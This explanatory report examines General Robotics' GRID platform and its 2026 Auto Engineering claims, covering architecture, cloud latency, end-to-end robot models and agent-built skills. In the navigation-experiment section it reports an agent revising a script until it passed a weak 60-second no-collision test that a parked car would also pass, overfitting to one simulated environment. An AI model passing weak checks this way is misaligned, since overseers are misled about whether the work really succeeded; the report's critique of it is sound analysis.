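# General Robotics' claims that AI wrote 80% of its platform's code and cut robot training time by 99%

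## What did General Robotics announce, and what is the company?

On 9 September 2026 General Robotics, a robotics software company in Redmond, Washington, announced that its platform, GRID (General Robot Intelligence Development), now does much of its own engineering. GRID connects robots from different manufacturers to a shared library of AI skills, such as recognising an object or pouring a liquid, so that the owner of a new robot does not have to write all of its software. Until then, a team of engineers at General Robotics had made those connections. Under the new approach, which the company calls Auto Engineering, AI agents set up the robots and build, test, deploy and repair the skills. These agents are language models that plan, call software tools, write code and act on the results.

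In its press release General Robotics (2026) gave four figures for the time this takes.

| Job | What the job is | Before | With Auto Engineering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot onboarding | Connecting a new robot to the platform, including drivers, configuration and calibration | One month | As little as two hours |
| Model ingestion | Adding a new AI model to the platform so that robots can use it | Three days | As little as 20 minutes |
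| Skill transfer | Making a skill for one form factor (body type, such as an arm or a drone) work on another | Three days | As little as 1.5 hours |
| New skill creation and deployment | Building a skill that the library lacks and putting it on a robot | Not given | As little as two days |

These are the company's own figures, and "as little as" describes the best case, not the usual one. SiliconANGLE's *General Robotics' GRID platform engineers itself, cutting robot setup to hours* (2026) says skill transfer takes an hour and a half "at most", which presents the best case as the worst. Jungco (2026), in *NVIDIA-Backed GRID*, an article for the technology site eWeek, was more careful, and noted that nobody had independently benchmarked the results and that the company gave no earlier time for creating a new skill. Without that earlier time, readers cannot calculate how much time a two-day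 process saves.

The claims that AI wrote 80% of GRID's code and that robot training time fell by 99% come from *Nvidia-Backed Robot Platform Says AI Wrote 80% Of Its Code*, a short summary that the technology journalist John Koetsier published on his website. Neither number appears in the press release. Koetsier attributes the 80% figure to General Robotics but doesn't explain how it was counted. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that interviewed the company's chief executive, did not report the 80% figure, and neither did SiliconANGLE or Jungco.

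The 99% figure is harder to trace. It appears only in Koetsier's headline, which applies it to "robot training time". The article's text gives cuts of 99.7% for onboarding and nearly 98% for skill transfer, both of which can be calculated from the press release's figures, but it gives no percentage for training. The headline probably rounds the onboarding figure and relabels it as training. Onboarding is a different job, since an engineer can install drivers and calibrate a camera without the robot learning anything.

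Koetsier also reports that a robot may need a few hours for its first new task, and that later skills can take only 10 to 15 minutes to deploy. This is hard to reconcile with the two days in the press release, unless the 10 to 15 minutes cover only putting a skill on a robot and the two days also include creating it.

The company's descriptions of how much the platform does alone vary. In its press release, the company calls GRID "an agentic system that now engineers itself". Chief executive Ashish Kapoor was more modest when he told GeekWire that "we can magnify and accelerate each engineer's capability", which sounds like engineers using a very good tool.

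### The company

Kapoor founded the company in 2023 with Sai Vemprala, now its chief technology officer, and Shuhang Chen. All three came from Microsoft. Kapoor had spent 17 years there, rising to general manager of autonomous systems and robotics research, and had created AirSim, an open-source simulator for drones. A simulator calculates how a robot and its surroundings would behave, so developers can crash a virtual drone repeatedly without damaging a real one.

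General Robotics was originally called Scaled Foundations. GeekWire's *ChatGPT for robots* reported that it launched with five employees, a focus on drones, and money from two investors, Khosla Ventures and E14 Fund. The article also lists Dinesh Narayanan, then head of commercialization, as a co-founder, but the 2026 coverage names only the other three. The comparison with ChatGPT had some basis, because Kapoor had co-written a Microsoft paper earlier that year on using ChatGPT to turn simple prompts into instructions for robots.

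*GRID* (Vemprala, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the platform, argued that engineers too often tailor a robot's intelligence to one application, at great expense, and that the result does not carry over when the task changes. The founders still make much the same complaint. The paper proposed letting a language model choose among existing AI models, write the code that joins them, and correct that code after trying it in simulation. The simulator, AirGen, extended AirSim, and the demonstrations all involved aerial robots. In *Agentic Architectures for Robotics* (2025), the company reported tests on two robot arms, a drone, a four-legged robot and a humanoid.

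So GRID has included a language model that writes robot code from the beginning, and by 2025 its agents were also composing new skills. In September 2026, General Robotics announced that the agents also connect robots, bring in new models, build the simulations for training, and work out what went wrong after deployment. The company says that GRID stores what it learns from each job, for use in the next, in knowledge graphs, which are databases of items (here robots, tasks, models, calibrations and failures) and the links between them.

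The company took its present name in 2025. It now has about 50 employees, most of them engineers, and has raised nearly $34 million, GeekWire reported. The venture firm Construct Capital led the latest round in April 2026, which PitchBook, a company that tracks private investment, put at $25 million. The consulting firm Accenture (2026) announced that it had taken part in the round, without disclosing terms. It also announced a partnership to bring GRID to manufacturers and logistics companies, so one of the investors is also helping to sell the product.

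Kapoor told GeekWire that General Robotics has roughly a dozen customers in manufacturing, logistics, energy and defence, and revenue in the millions of dollars. The press release describes some of them as "global top 5 companies" in fields such as car making and port operations, but names none. GeekWire names one, HTX, the science and technology agency of Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, which has worked with the company for about a year and a half. The two firms that lent their names to the press release, Fanuc and Galaxea, make robots. General Robotics is an authorised Fanuc integrator, meaning it fits Fanuc's robots into customers' operations. A dozen customers is respectable for a company of this size, but it is a small base for a claim about robots in general, especially across five form factors.

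### What "Nvidia-backed" means

General Robotics lists seven investors: the chip maker Nvidia, Construct Capital, Khosla Ventures, Accenture Ventures, E14, Shorooq and Valo Ventures. The company has raised about $34 million in total, so Nvidia's share cannot be large by Nvidia's standards. Nvidia also backs Generalist AI, another company that makes AI for robots. In June 2026 Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) reported a $400 million round in which Nvidia and other existing investors took part.

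Nvidia is also a supplier. GRID includes Nvidia's robot simulator, Isaac Sim, alongside AirGen, the simulator from its early years. The platform runs most of its AI skills on remote graphics processors instead of on the robot, and General Robotics' paper *Agentic Architectures for Robotics* benchmarks three graphics processors, all made by Nvidia. If GRID does well, Nvidia gains a user of its software and probably sells some chips. For GTC 2025, Nvidia's developer conference, the General Robotics team wrote a hands-on course, *Develop, Simulate, and Deploy Robot Intelligence With General Robotics*, which Nvidia still hosts. Students begin with a simulated robot, build a program for a task, improve it with recent AI models, and see it deployed on a real robot.

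Nvidia is also a competitor, as GeekWire noted, because it is developing its own robot models and deployment tools. Large suppliers can reasonably make small investments in companies that use their products, even ones that may become rivals. Nvidia's backing shows only that it thought the company was worth some investment, and is not evidence for or against the 80% and 99% claims.

### Why a robot needs engineers

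A new robot arm can do little beyond moving very precisely. Kapoor thinks robot makers build good hardware but often lack the expertise to put it to work in a particular place, such as a shipping terminal. Saman Farid, the head of a firm that rents out robots, makes the same point. Dina (2026), in *Formic raises $50M to move factory robots beyond single tasks*, quotes him as calling a capable robot and a productive one "two very different challenges".

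For example, General Robotics tested Auto Engineering on a laboratory task in which a robot arm pours liquid from a test tube into a beaker. Suppose a human engineer had to set this up.

The engineer begins with the manufacturer's software. Every manufacturer has its own API, the fixed set of commands that other programs use to control its robots, and usually its own drivers and messaging protocols. Some also have their own programming language. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) studied engineers at AKE Technologies, a firm that automates production lines. They write in RAPID, a language for ABB robots, and check the robots' movements by eye in ABB's simulator. Little of this knowledge helps with another brand of robot.

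The engineer also has to calibrate the camera with the arm. The camera locates the test tube relative to itself, but the arm needs the tube's position relative to its own base, so the engineer has to measure exactly where the camera is relative to that base. If that measurement is a centimetre out, the liquid spills onto the bench, however good the rest of the software is.

Once the robot is connected and calibrated, the engineer turns to perception, the software that interprets the sensor data. This software has to find the tube in the image, estimate its distance, and track the level of the liquid. It must also combine data from sensors that run at different speeds. Vemprala and colleagues give the example of cameras, which deliver data far less often than motion sensors, so the software has to align the two in time before using them together.

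Motion planning means finding a path for the arm's joints that reaches the tube, avoids the beaker and spills nothing. Even tasks that look simple take some thought. In one task that Fares and Herbold observed, an engineer had to make a robot retrace a path backwards. Besides reversing the order of the movements, the engineer had to change the type of some movements, add new ones or remove others, depending on the path. Other planning work is easy but long, so it is understandable that people would like a machine to do it. In another task, the engineers wrote a forward and a backward routine for every pair of positions that the robot might visit, which makes n(n − 1) routines for n positions, or 20 for five positions and 90 for ten.

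Written instructions do not work well for some movements. Pouring is plausibly one of them, because the right tilt depends on how the liquid is flowing at that moment. For such movements, engineers can train a policy, a model that turns what a robot senses into movements. Training takes many examples, and robots have no equivalent of the web text and pictures that other AI models learn from. Collecting examples on real robots is slow and costly, so engineers generate many of them in simulation. They also test the policy in simulation first, then on the real robot, since a simulated liquid may not behave quite like a real one.

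Robot onboarding covers roughly the first two of these jobs, the manufacturer's software and the calibration. Making a skill involves the rest, which are perception, planning, training and testing. General Robotics' figures of two hours for onboarding and two days for a new skill are therefore consistent, and time saved on onboarding doesn't count as time saved on training.

In an undated job advertisement, *Forward deployed engineer (Robotics)*, General Robotics sought someone to onboard customers' robots, deploy AI models to them, run field tests and diagnose faults. The engineer would spend up to half their time travelling and needed at least two years' experience with robotics or machine learning algorithms. They would also help automate their own job by turning what works in the field into automated features of GRID.

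*Agentic Architectures for Robotics* defines a skill as any bounded capability that lets a robot do something useful. Detecting an object is a skill, and so is opening a door, which contains several smaller skills. A skill can use any method, from a neural network to a decades-old planning algorithm. A policy is one possible way to build a skill. The pouring skill might contain a policy, but an object detector does not, because it moves nothing. An AI agent uses a skill by calling it as a function. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that giving the agent a new skill does not change the weights of its language model.

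An agent differs from a chatbot in that it works in a loop. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) uses a definition from the AI company Anthropic, which describes agents as language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". With a robot, some of that feedback has to come from the physical world. For example, the agent should check that there is liquid in the beaker before it treats the pouring as done. An agent can direct a robot on the job, calling the object detector and then the grasping skill. It can also do the engineer's work beforehand, such as writing the driver code or setting up the training of a policy. General Robotics calls this second use Auto Engineering.

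## How does GRID turn a request into robot behaviour?

GRID has three layers: a library of skills, a standard set of commands for each robot form factor, and a language model that combines the skills and commands to carry out a request. General Robotics described this design in *Agentic Architectures for Robotics*, two years after the first version of the platform.

Vemprala and colleagues called that first version a "Foundation Mosaic", in which GPT-4 combined existing AI models. In one demonstration, the user typed one request, asking GRID to find a safe landing place for a drone in a single aerial image. A model that answers questions about images reported some grassy areas, a segmentation model (which marks the pixels belonging to an object) outlined the grass, and a depth model showed which parts of it were flat. None of the three models was specific to landing drones, so the result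 depended on how GPT-4 combined them.

### Skills in the cloud

In the 2025 design, each skill runs as a separate service on remote servers with graphics processors. The service takes an input in a fixed format, such as a camera image with the words "red apple", and returns an output in another, such as the apple's outline. Fixed formats matter because one skill's output is often the next skill's input. For example, a grasp planner should be able to use the apple's outline whichever model produced it.

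General Robotics chose the cloud mainly for capacity. A computer small enough to fit on a robot can run only a few AI models at once, and engineers often have to shrink each model to suit the chip. Remote servers can keep a large library of models ready and run several at once. The company can also improve a skill for every connected robot with one update.

This was a change of mind, or at least of emphasis, since in 2023 Vemprala and colleagues thought it important that robot AI could run on the robot itself, partly because some robots work where the internet connection is poor or absent. They also allowed for a setup where a small model on the robot acts and a larger one in the cloud occasionally corrects it. Poor connections are still a problem for GRID, because a robot that relies on a remote object detector can't detect objects when the connection drops.

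### One set of commands per form factor

GRID's middle layer deals with the robots' incompatible software by defining one set of Python commands for each form factor (arms, humanoids, quadrupeds, wheeled robots and drones). For an arm, `move_to(pose)` moves the gripper to a given position and orientation. An agent can send that command to a UR5 arm or a Franka arm, although different companies make them. `get_image()` returns a picture from either a Zed or a RealSense camera.

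A driver translates each command into the manufacturer's own instructions. Writing the driver is a large part of robot onboarding. Once an arm has a driver, a program written for another arm should run on it with little change. The same commands control simulated robots, so an agent can try a program in simulation before running it on the real machine.

The benefit is smaller between form factors. A drone and an arm can share an object detector, but a program that closes a gripper is no use to a drone that has no gripper. General Robotics claims only "limited" reuse across form factors from this layer, which fits its later announcement that skill transfer still takes an hour and a half at best.

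A shared set of commands may also have a drawback, because it can include only what all the robots in the group can do. If one arm can feel how hard it is pressing and another can't, the shared set has to leave out commands that rely on touch. This hardly matters for picking up an apple, but it could matter a lot for pushing a plug into a socket.

### The language model in charge

The top layer is an AI agent. In its tests, the company mostly used GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 as the agent, though GRID can use other language models. The agent reaches the skills and the robot commands through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for describing software tools to language models. GRID gives the agent each tool's inputs and outputs, a description in ordinary language, and examples of use. The agent uses this information to choose a tool and fill in the inputs. It calls an object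 detector the same way it calls a command that moves an arm.

This works only if the agent reads the right descriptions. General Robotics acknowledges that a large catalogue of tools can overwhelm a language model, so the software has to select only the few relevant descriptions. This problem grows with the library, which is awkward because a large library is the platform's main attraction.

Tool invocation is one of two ways the agent can work. The agent calls one tool, reads the result, and then chooses the next call. This suits tasks that chain existing skills, such as detecting objects, choosing one and grasping it. Because the language model receives each result, it can change its plan when something goes wrong.

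In code generation, the agent writes a Python program that calls the tools, and GRID runs it. Some tasks need this because they involve calculations or because the robot has to repeat something quickly. For example, a robot that avoids obstacles must repeatedly estimate depth and adjust its steering, and consulting a language model each time would be far too slow. General Robotics argues that robots need code generation more than ordinary software does, because robots keep encountering tasks for which nobody has written a function, while an agent that books meetings can rely on existing APIs for nearly everything.

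The drawback of code generation is that the language model finishes its work before the robot moves, so the program can react to events only in ways that the agent wrote into it. When General Robotics told a four-legged robot to search an area for a yellow warning sign, the agent wrote a loop that repeated two skills until the robot found the sign. One skill used a depth model to choose the safest direction to walk, and the other looked for the sign. Such a loop would not have helped the robot get past a locked door.

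For harder tasks, GRID can divide the work among four agents. The orchestrator talks to the user, tracks the task and passes jobs to the others. The planning agent writes a list of steps and must cite the documentation or example that each step relies on. The coding agent turns the plan into a program. The critic agent checks the output and proposes another attempt if it finds a fault.

The critic dates from 2023, when GRID used two language models, an "actor" that planned and wrote code and a "critic" that reviewed the plan. Vemprala and colleagues found that the review reduced errors but gave no numbers. The citations are newer and probably more useful, because an engineer can use them to check whether a step follows from the manual or the language model made it up. For simple tasks, one agent does everything.

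### Picking up an apple

General Robotics gave GRID a UR5e arm with a two-fingered gripper and a Zed camera, and asked it to "pick up the red apple and place it in the silver cup". The agent used code generation. Its program worked roughly as follows:

1. Take a colour image and a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance in metres.
2. Send the colour image and the words "red apple" to Grounded SAM 2, a segmentation model, which returns the pixels that belong to the apple.
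3. Send both images, the apple's pixels and the camera matrix to a grasp skill, which works out how two fingers could hold the apple.
4. Move the gripper to a pose just short of the apple, move in, close the fingers and lift.
5. Use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to find where the apple should go, then move it there and let go.

The camera matrix in step 3 describes the camera's lens, and the software needs it to turn pixels into distances. If the apple's centre is in column *u* of the image, at depth *Z*, its sideways distance from the middle of the camera's view is

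X = (u − c) × Z / f

where *c* is the column at the centre of the image and *f* is the focal length in pixels. Suppose the apple is 100 pixels to the right of centre and 0.6 metres away, and the focal length is 500 pixels. Then it is 100 × 0.6 / 500 = 0.12 metres, or 12 centimetres, to the right. The same calculation with rows gives its height in the view. The software then uses the calibration from onboarding to convert this position into one relative to the arm's base.

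In step 4, the underlying grasp model supplies only the final pose of the gripper. Moving the arm straight there might knock the apple over, so the grasp skill also included an approach and a lift. General Robotics notes that the result depended heavily on having skills this good. The language model arranged the steps sensibly, but much of the ability to carry them out was already built into the skill library.

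The agent's first program produced what the company calls "reasonable behavior". Without further training, the skill also handled cans, fruit and computer hard drives in place of the apple. These demonstrations show that GRID can do the task, but the company gave no success rates.

The program also ran "open loop", meaning the agent did not check its progress along the way. If the apple had rolled away after step 1, the arm would presumably have closed its fingers on nothing.

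### Cleaning up the table

To deal with failures, General Robotics saved the apple program as a tool that an agent could call. It then asked GRID to clean up the table and put everything in the bin on the left. A vision-language model identified a plastic bag, a can and a bottle. This time the agent used tool invocation, calling the tool to pick up the can and put it in the bin, then doing the same with the bottle. The agent tried again whenever the robot failed to detect or grasp an object, and continued until the table was clear.

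GRID used code generation for the part that is the same every time and tool invocation for the part that needs judgement. Retrying helps because small error rates add up over a chain of skills. If picking up an object takes four steps and each works 95% of the time, all four work only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Allowing one retry of the whole sequence raises the chance of success to about 97%.

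That calculation assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, which is often false. A segmentation model that misses a glass bottle once will probably miss it again. The agent also has to detect the failure, using the same kinds of model that may have caused it.

Agents can also adapt a saved program. When General Robotics asked the agent to sort the drinks cans into one bin for Coke and another for other brands, it added a question about each can's brand before the pick-and-place step. When the company asked for pictures of an object from all sides, the agent wrote new functions to hold the object up to the camera and rotate the gripper.

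### What can run remotely?

The delay in calling a remote skill limits what the skill can do. General Robotics measured this delay by sending a small image (640 × 480 pixels) from a computer in Seattle to servers in the western United States. The table gives the average times over HTTP, the ordinary web protocol, for two Nvidia processors, the powerful H100 and the older, cheaper T4.

| Skill | Model | Total delay, H100 | Part spent running the model, H100 | Total delay, T4 |
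| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation | OneFormer | 120 ms | 73 ms | 281 ms |
| Depth estimation | ZoeDepth | 172 ms | 57 ms | 290 ms |
| Object detection | OWLv2 | 230 ms | 183 ms | 701 ms |
| Answering questions about an image | Moondream | 1,400 ms | 1,352 ms | 3,507 ms |

A robot moving at one metre per second travels 12 centimetres while it waits for segmentation and 1.4 metres while it waits for the vision-language model. Segmentation is therefore quick enough to guide a slow robot around a room. The vision-language model is too slow for that, but it can still check whether the table is clear. Neither delay matters much for the apple, because it doesn't move.

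A faster processor shortens only some of these delays. Nearly all of Moondream's delay is computation, so it runs much faster on the H100 than on the T4. Even on the H100, the network accounts for two-thirds of the delay in depth estimation, probably because the server has to send back a distance for every pixel. Keeping a connection open, instead of making a new request each time, cuts segmentation time to 100 milliseconds, or ten images per second.

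The way a program combines skills also affects how fast they run. General Robotics ran a depth model about five times per second, then added segmentation, an object detector and a vision-language model. The whole group slowed to about once per second because the program waited for the slowest model before starting again. When the company let each model run separately, the fast ones returned to their normal speed.

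These figures leave out the time the robot spends waiting for the agent's language model to choose each step in tool invocation. *Agentic Architectures for Robotics* gives no measurement of that wait.

Balance and joint control need much faster responses. A controller that corrects a robot's joints 50 times per second has 20 milliseconds for each correction. General Robotics found that a short control message took about 4 to 8 milliseconds to reach a server in the western United States, depending on the protocol. Sending a sensor reading and receiving a command would therefore take about 8 to 16 milliseconds, which only just fits. With simulated network trouble, each message took 11 to 24 milliseconds, so the correction would arrive late. Each message to a server in the eastern United States took at least 36 milliseconds, even on a good connection.

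These are averages, and one late correction can make a walking robot fall. GRID therefore keeps walking, other fast control and emergency fallbacks on the robot, and uses the cloud for perception and planning.

### Separate skills or one large model?

Many robotics companies reject this layered design and build end-to-end models, usually called vision-language-action models. These models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, without a separate object detector or grasp planner.

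General Robotics objects to these models chiefly because they learn mostly from recordings of people operating robots by remote control, which are expensive to collect. An object detector can learn from the enormous supply of pictures on the web, so its training data probably includes many more apples than any robot's. The company also argues that an end-to-end model may copy the movements in its training data without learning the task. And when it drops the apple, engineers can't easily tell whether it misjudged the position or the grip. In GRID, they can look at the apple's outline and the planned grasp, and they can add a skill without retraining the rest.

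In one of the company's examples, a robot arm plays chess. The company gave the arm skills for reading the board, and GPT-5 chose the moves. When the team added Stockfish, a specialist chess program, as another skill, the robot played much better. GPT-5 still ran the game and answered questions. Asked which opening they had played, it correctly named the Queen's Gambit Declined but listed two of its own moves in the wrong order. An end-to-end robot model of the time could not have played chess without a lot of retraining. However, few customers need a robot that plays chess, and the example doesn't involve delicate handling, where end-to-end models are strongest.

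Physical Intelligence, which builds end-to-end models, has produced good evidence on delicate handling. (Khosla Ventures has invested in both companies.) The company says its April 2025 model, π0.5, could clean up a kitchen that was new to it. It also says that in November 2025 it used reinforcement learning, or practice with rewards, to make its models faster and more reliable. At that stage, it still got its best results by training a separate version for each task. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that one general model now matches those specialised versions at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes.

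The shirt-folding experiment is the most relevant to GRID because it used a pair of UR5e arms, the same type that picked up the apple. *π0.7* explains that the company had collected folding data on a smaller, lighter robot and none on the UR5e. The model folded shirts successfully on the UR5e 80% of the time. Ten expert human operators, who were also trying the task on that robot for the first time, managed 80.6%. The model also changed the technique in its training data. People operating the small robot usually tilted the gripper to take hold of the cloth, but on the UR5e the model gripped it from directly above, which suited the longer arms better.

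This answers much of General Robotics' objection about copying, and part of the one about data. Ai and colleagues made more data usable, including clumsy attempts, failures and videos of people. They labelled robot attempts for speed, quality and mistakes, then asked the finished model for fast, high-quality work without mistakes. With these labels, the model kept improving as they added data, even though average quality fell, whereas extra data without labels sometimes made the model worse.

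End-to-end models can also combine what they have learned, which General Robotics leaves to the language model. When told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, π0.7 did part of the task after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then used those spoken instructions to train a higher-level model, which could direct the robot without the person. Physical Intelligence found only two recordings involving air fryers in its own data, though a public dataset had some related material.

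A deeper problem for GRID is that its separate skills can pass only limited information to one another. They exchange text, outlines and poses, and anything one skill leaves out is lost to the next. Ai and colleagues point out that the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle, and that a neatly folded shirt is hard to describe in words. Text, outlines and poses are enough for an apple, which keeps its shape, but a half-folded shirt has no single pose. π0.7 deals with this partly by using generated pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later.

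Even so, 80% would be a poor result on a production line. Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% on familiar tasks, but only 60% to 80% on unfamiliar tasks or unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. They also say that, with so much training data, they can't always be sure a task is new.

Some evidence suggests that general robot models can do better in factories. Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026) reports a 96% success rate for Google DeepMind's model in a factory trial with humanoid robots, though the article is an AI-written summary of another outlet's report and deserves some caution. *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) reports that Skild AI, which sells a "universal brain" for robots, has hundreds of robots working in factories and earned about $30 million in under six months of 2025.

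On the published evidence, end-to-end models are ahead at delicate handling, because Physical Intelligence has measured success rates while General Robotics has shown demonstrations. But the two designs are more alike than the argument suggests. π0.7 normally works with two other models, one that chooses the next step and one that draws the pictures. It can also tolerate a delay of up to 240 milliseconds, because it plans a short run of movements at a time. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence has offered its models to customers as a cloud service.

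GRID can use a trained policy as one of its skills. When General Robotics asked a humanoid robot to hand a bag of crisps to the nearest person, a vision-language model found the bag, a trained policy picked it up, and other skills found the person. In 2023 the founders planned to train the whole mosaic as one network, using data from simulation. In its 2026 press release, as carried by the Malaysian news agency Bernama, General Robotics promises that GRID will improve as the models in its library do, whichever approach they take.

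That is a sensible hedge, but it doesn't remove the risk. If one model can detect the apple, plan the grasp and move the arm, customers have less need for a library of separate skills. GRID would still be useful for connecting robots, hosting models and checking results, but other companies can offer those services too.

Kyle Vedder, one of π0.7's creators, expects the large models to win. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* appeals to the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Vedder predicts that robot models will develop as language models did, first by imitating huge numbers of examples and then through reinforcement learning, which for robots would happen in simulation. Nvidia is backing both approaches. *Practice Makes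 Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes the company's plans for AI agents that write readable robot code, alongside GR00T 2, its latest robot model.

In the newest results, general-purpose language models have overtaken specialised robot models, which complicates the argument. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 rank first and second in the index of robot-control systems behind Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The best system now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks in five benchmarks, up from 25% three months earlier. This supports General Robotics' decision to put a general language model in charge, and GRID can adopt each new one as it appears. The results don't show how many separate skills such a model will need. Playground also found that robots are still slow, that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and that the most capable systems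 cost the most to run.

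## What does Auto Engineering automate?

Before GRID's agent could tell an arm to pick up an apple, engineers had to connect the arm and prepare the grasp skill. Auto Engineering has AI agents do that preparation too. General Robotics describes the work as a loop. The agents connect a robot and add the AI models it needs. When a customer asks for a task, the agents choose the skills, build a simulation, and train and test anything new there. They then put the result on the robot, watch for failures and decide what to change, returning to an earlier step if needed.

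Jungco lists four "harnesses" that carry out Auto Engineering. A harness is the software around an AI agent that gives it tools, instructions, feedback and limits. The four cover configuration and calibration, simulation, skill creation, and real-world deployment and evaluation. The same language model could work in all four, because the harness determines what the model can do. For example, an agent needs commands for placing virtual objects to build simulations, and access to a real camera to calibrate a robot.

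The company's main public example is the laboratory pouring task. In the GeekWire interview, *General Robotics, led by Microsoft vets*, Bishop (2026) reported that the company tested Auto Engineering on progressively harder versions of this task. The press release and news coverage only outline each step. Researchers, including some at General Robotics, have published much more detailed methods for most of the steps.

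### Configuration and calibration

For the pouring task, this harness has to produce a working driver for the arm and an accurate position for the camera. General Robotics has announced how long onboarding takes but did not explain the method in its press release.

An agent could write the driver from the manufacturer's manual and then check it on the robot, for example by telling a joint to turn five degrees and reading the joint's sensor to see whether it did.

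Calibration also suits an agent, because the usual method produces a number that the agent can use to check the result. For a camera fixed beside the bench, an engineer attaches a printed pattern to the gripper and moves the arm through a series of poses. In each pose, the joint sensors give the gripper's position relative to the arm's base, and the image gives the pattern's position relative to the camera. Software then finds the camera position that best fits all the poses. The remaining mismatch shows how good the estimate is, so an agent that finds a mismatch of 8 millimetres can collect more poses and try again. A person still has to bolt down the arm, mount the camera and attach the pattern.

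The pouring robot may also need a new AI model, perhaps one trained on glassware, because test tubes are transparent and a depth camera often measures the distance to whatever is behind them. To add a model, an agent would have to install it on a server, convert its inputs and outputs to GRID's fixed formats, write a description for other agents and test it on some images. This is mostly ordinary software work and the least surprising part of Auto Engineering.

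### Simulation

With Auto Engineering, GRID's agents build the simulation as well as operate it. In 2025, the agents could already start a simulator, choose an existing environment, reset it and check its state. Students on Nvidia's course about GRID also began with the robot, sensor, AI model and surroundings in place.

For the pouring task, the agent would need a virtual arm, tube and beaker of the right sizes and weights, and a liquid that flows. Simulators often approximate a liquid with many small particles, which is slow and inexact. The agent would also need a way to score each attempt, such as the share of the liquid that ends up in the beaker.

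*GaP* (Goldberg, 2026) describes a similar harness. Its agents write a robot program as a graph whose nodes are perception, planning or control skills from an open library. They generate a simulation, rehearse many versions of the task in parallel with different graphs, and use the results to improve the program. Goldberg designed it for jobs where objects vary in shape and position more than in fixed automation, which describes a laboratory bench quite well. Results on eight benchmark tasks, four simulated and four real, suggest that GaP can succeed significantly more often than the methods it was compared with. GaP makes General Robotics' description plausible, but it can't show how well GRID's version works.

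### The 2025 navigation experiment

*Agentic Architectures for Robotics* describes a simpler version of this cycle, in which General Robotics asked GRID for a general-purpose "safe navigation" skill for a wheeled robot with only an ordinary colour camera. The agent had a simulator and a library of AI models. It planned to check the documentation, then wrote a script, started the simulator with a virtual car, ran the script and read the output.

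The script passed each camera image to MiDaS, a model that estimates depth from a single picture. Nearer surfaces have higher values in MiDaS's output, so a patch of high values ahead suggests an obstacle. The agent wrote three versions:

1. The first version looked at the highest value in the centre of the image, with a threshold of 200. The script ran for 60 seconds, and the simulator reported a collision. The agent suspected that the car was missing obstacles to the side, or that the threshold was wrong.
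2. The second version covered a wider area and used the 90th percentile, which one stray pixel cannot distort, with a threshold of 100. It also logged the values. The car collided again, but the log showed that the values had stayed below 100 throughout, so the car had never tried to stop. The agent concluded that the script might be checking the wrong part of the image.
3. The third version checked the upper part of the image, where walls were more likely to appear. The car now stopped at obstacles, turned right for one second, and checked again until the way was clear.

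This is competent debugging. The logging in the second version was the important step because it showed whether the car braked too late or never detected the wall.

The test was weak, however. The company required only 60 seconds without a collision, which a parked car would also have achieved, and reports that the agent kept revising the script until it passed. In the published log excerpt for the last run, the car stops and turns, but there is no collision result. The agent also appears to have fitted its rule to the walls of one simulated environment, so "general-purpose" is too strong, and the company reports no trial of the skill on a real robot.

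A badly chosen test would cause the same problem in the laboratory. If the test only required the agent to avoid spills, the agent could pass by never tilting the tube, so the test must also require that liquid end up in the beaker.

### From a video to a skill

The skill-creation harness begins by working out what is missing. For the pouring task, the library may already contain skills for finding the beaker and moving the tube above it. That leaves the tilt, which depends on how full the tube is. Take a straight tube of length *L* and inner radius *r*, at least half full, with liquid to a depth *h* when upright. The liquid reaches the lip at an angle θ from the vertical, where

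tan θ = (L − h) / r

A tube 15 centimetres long with a radius of 0.75 centimetres starts to pour when tilted about 53 degrees from upright if the liquid is 14 centimetres deep, and about 76 degrees if it is 12 centimetres deep. The robot must then keep tilting as the tube empties. An engineer could program this motion, given a good measurement of the liquid's level, or train a policy to do it.

Jungco and Koetsier both describe an example from the company in which GRID did this from a short video. GRID recreated the motion in simulation, generated its own training data, trained the skill and, in Jungco's account, deployed it to a robot. Neither writer identifies the task or the methods GRID used. Suppose the video shows a laboratory technician pouring from a tube.

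**Recovering the motion.** The closest published match, *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), needs one video of a person doing the task, from a camera that records depth as well as colour. It uses existing vision models to build a simulated copy of the scene and estimate how the robot and the objects should move. For the pouring task, the result would include the tube's position and tilt at each moment. Depth helps because, in an ordinary video, a small beaker nearby can look the same as a large one farther away. Jungco and Koetsier don't mention whether GRID needs a depth camera.

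*Real2Gym* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also builds simulations from videos, then checks that the reconstructed actions work under the simulator's physics. This check should catch errors such as a hand passing through the tube.

**Adapting the motion to the robot.** A robot's arm has different proportions from a person's, so copying the person's joint angles would put the tube in the wrong place. *DreamControl* (Kalaria, Harithas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training humanoid robots that General Robotics staff co-wrote, uses optimisation to keep the relative positions and angles of the joints as close as possible to the person's while allowing for different limb lengths. The robot's hand can still miss the point that the person's hand reached, so *Video2Sim2Real* corrects the robot's path in simulation at key moments. In pouring, these might include the tube's arrival above the beaker.

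**Generating training data.** A policy needs far more variety than one video of one tube in one place. *Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models* (Heppert, Nguyen and Valada, 2026) transfers a single human demonstration into a simulation, where a programmed expert can repeat the task any number of times for the policy to imitate. Across three tasks, this raised the success rate by an average of 26.6% over a recent method, and the policy then ran on a real robot without further training.

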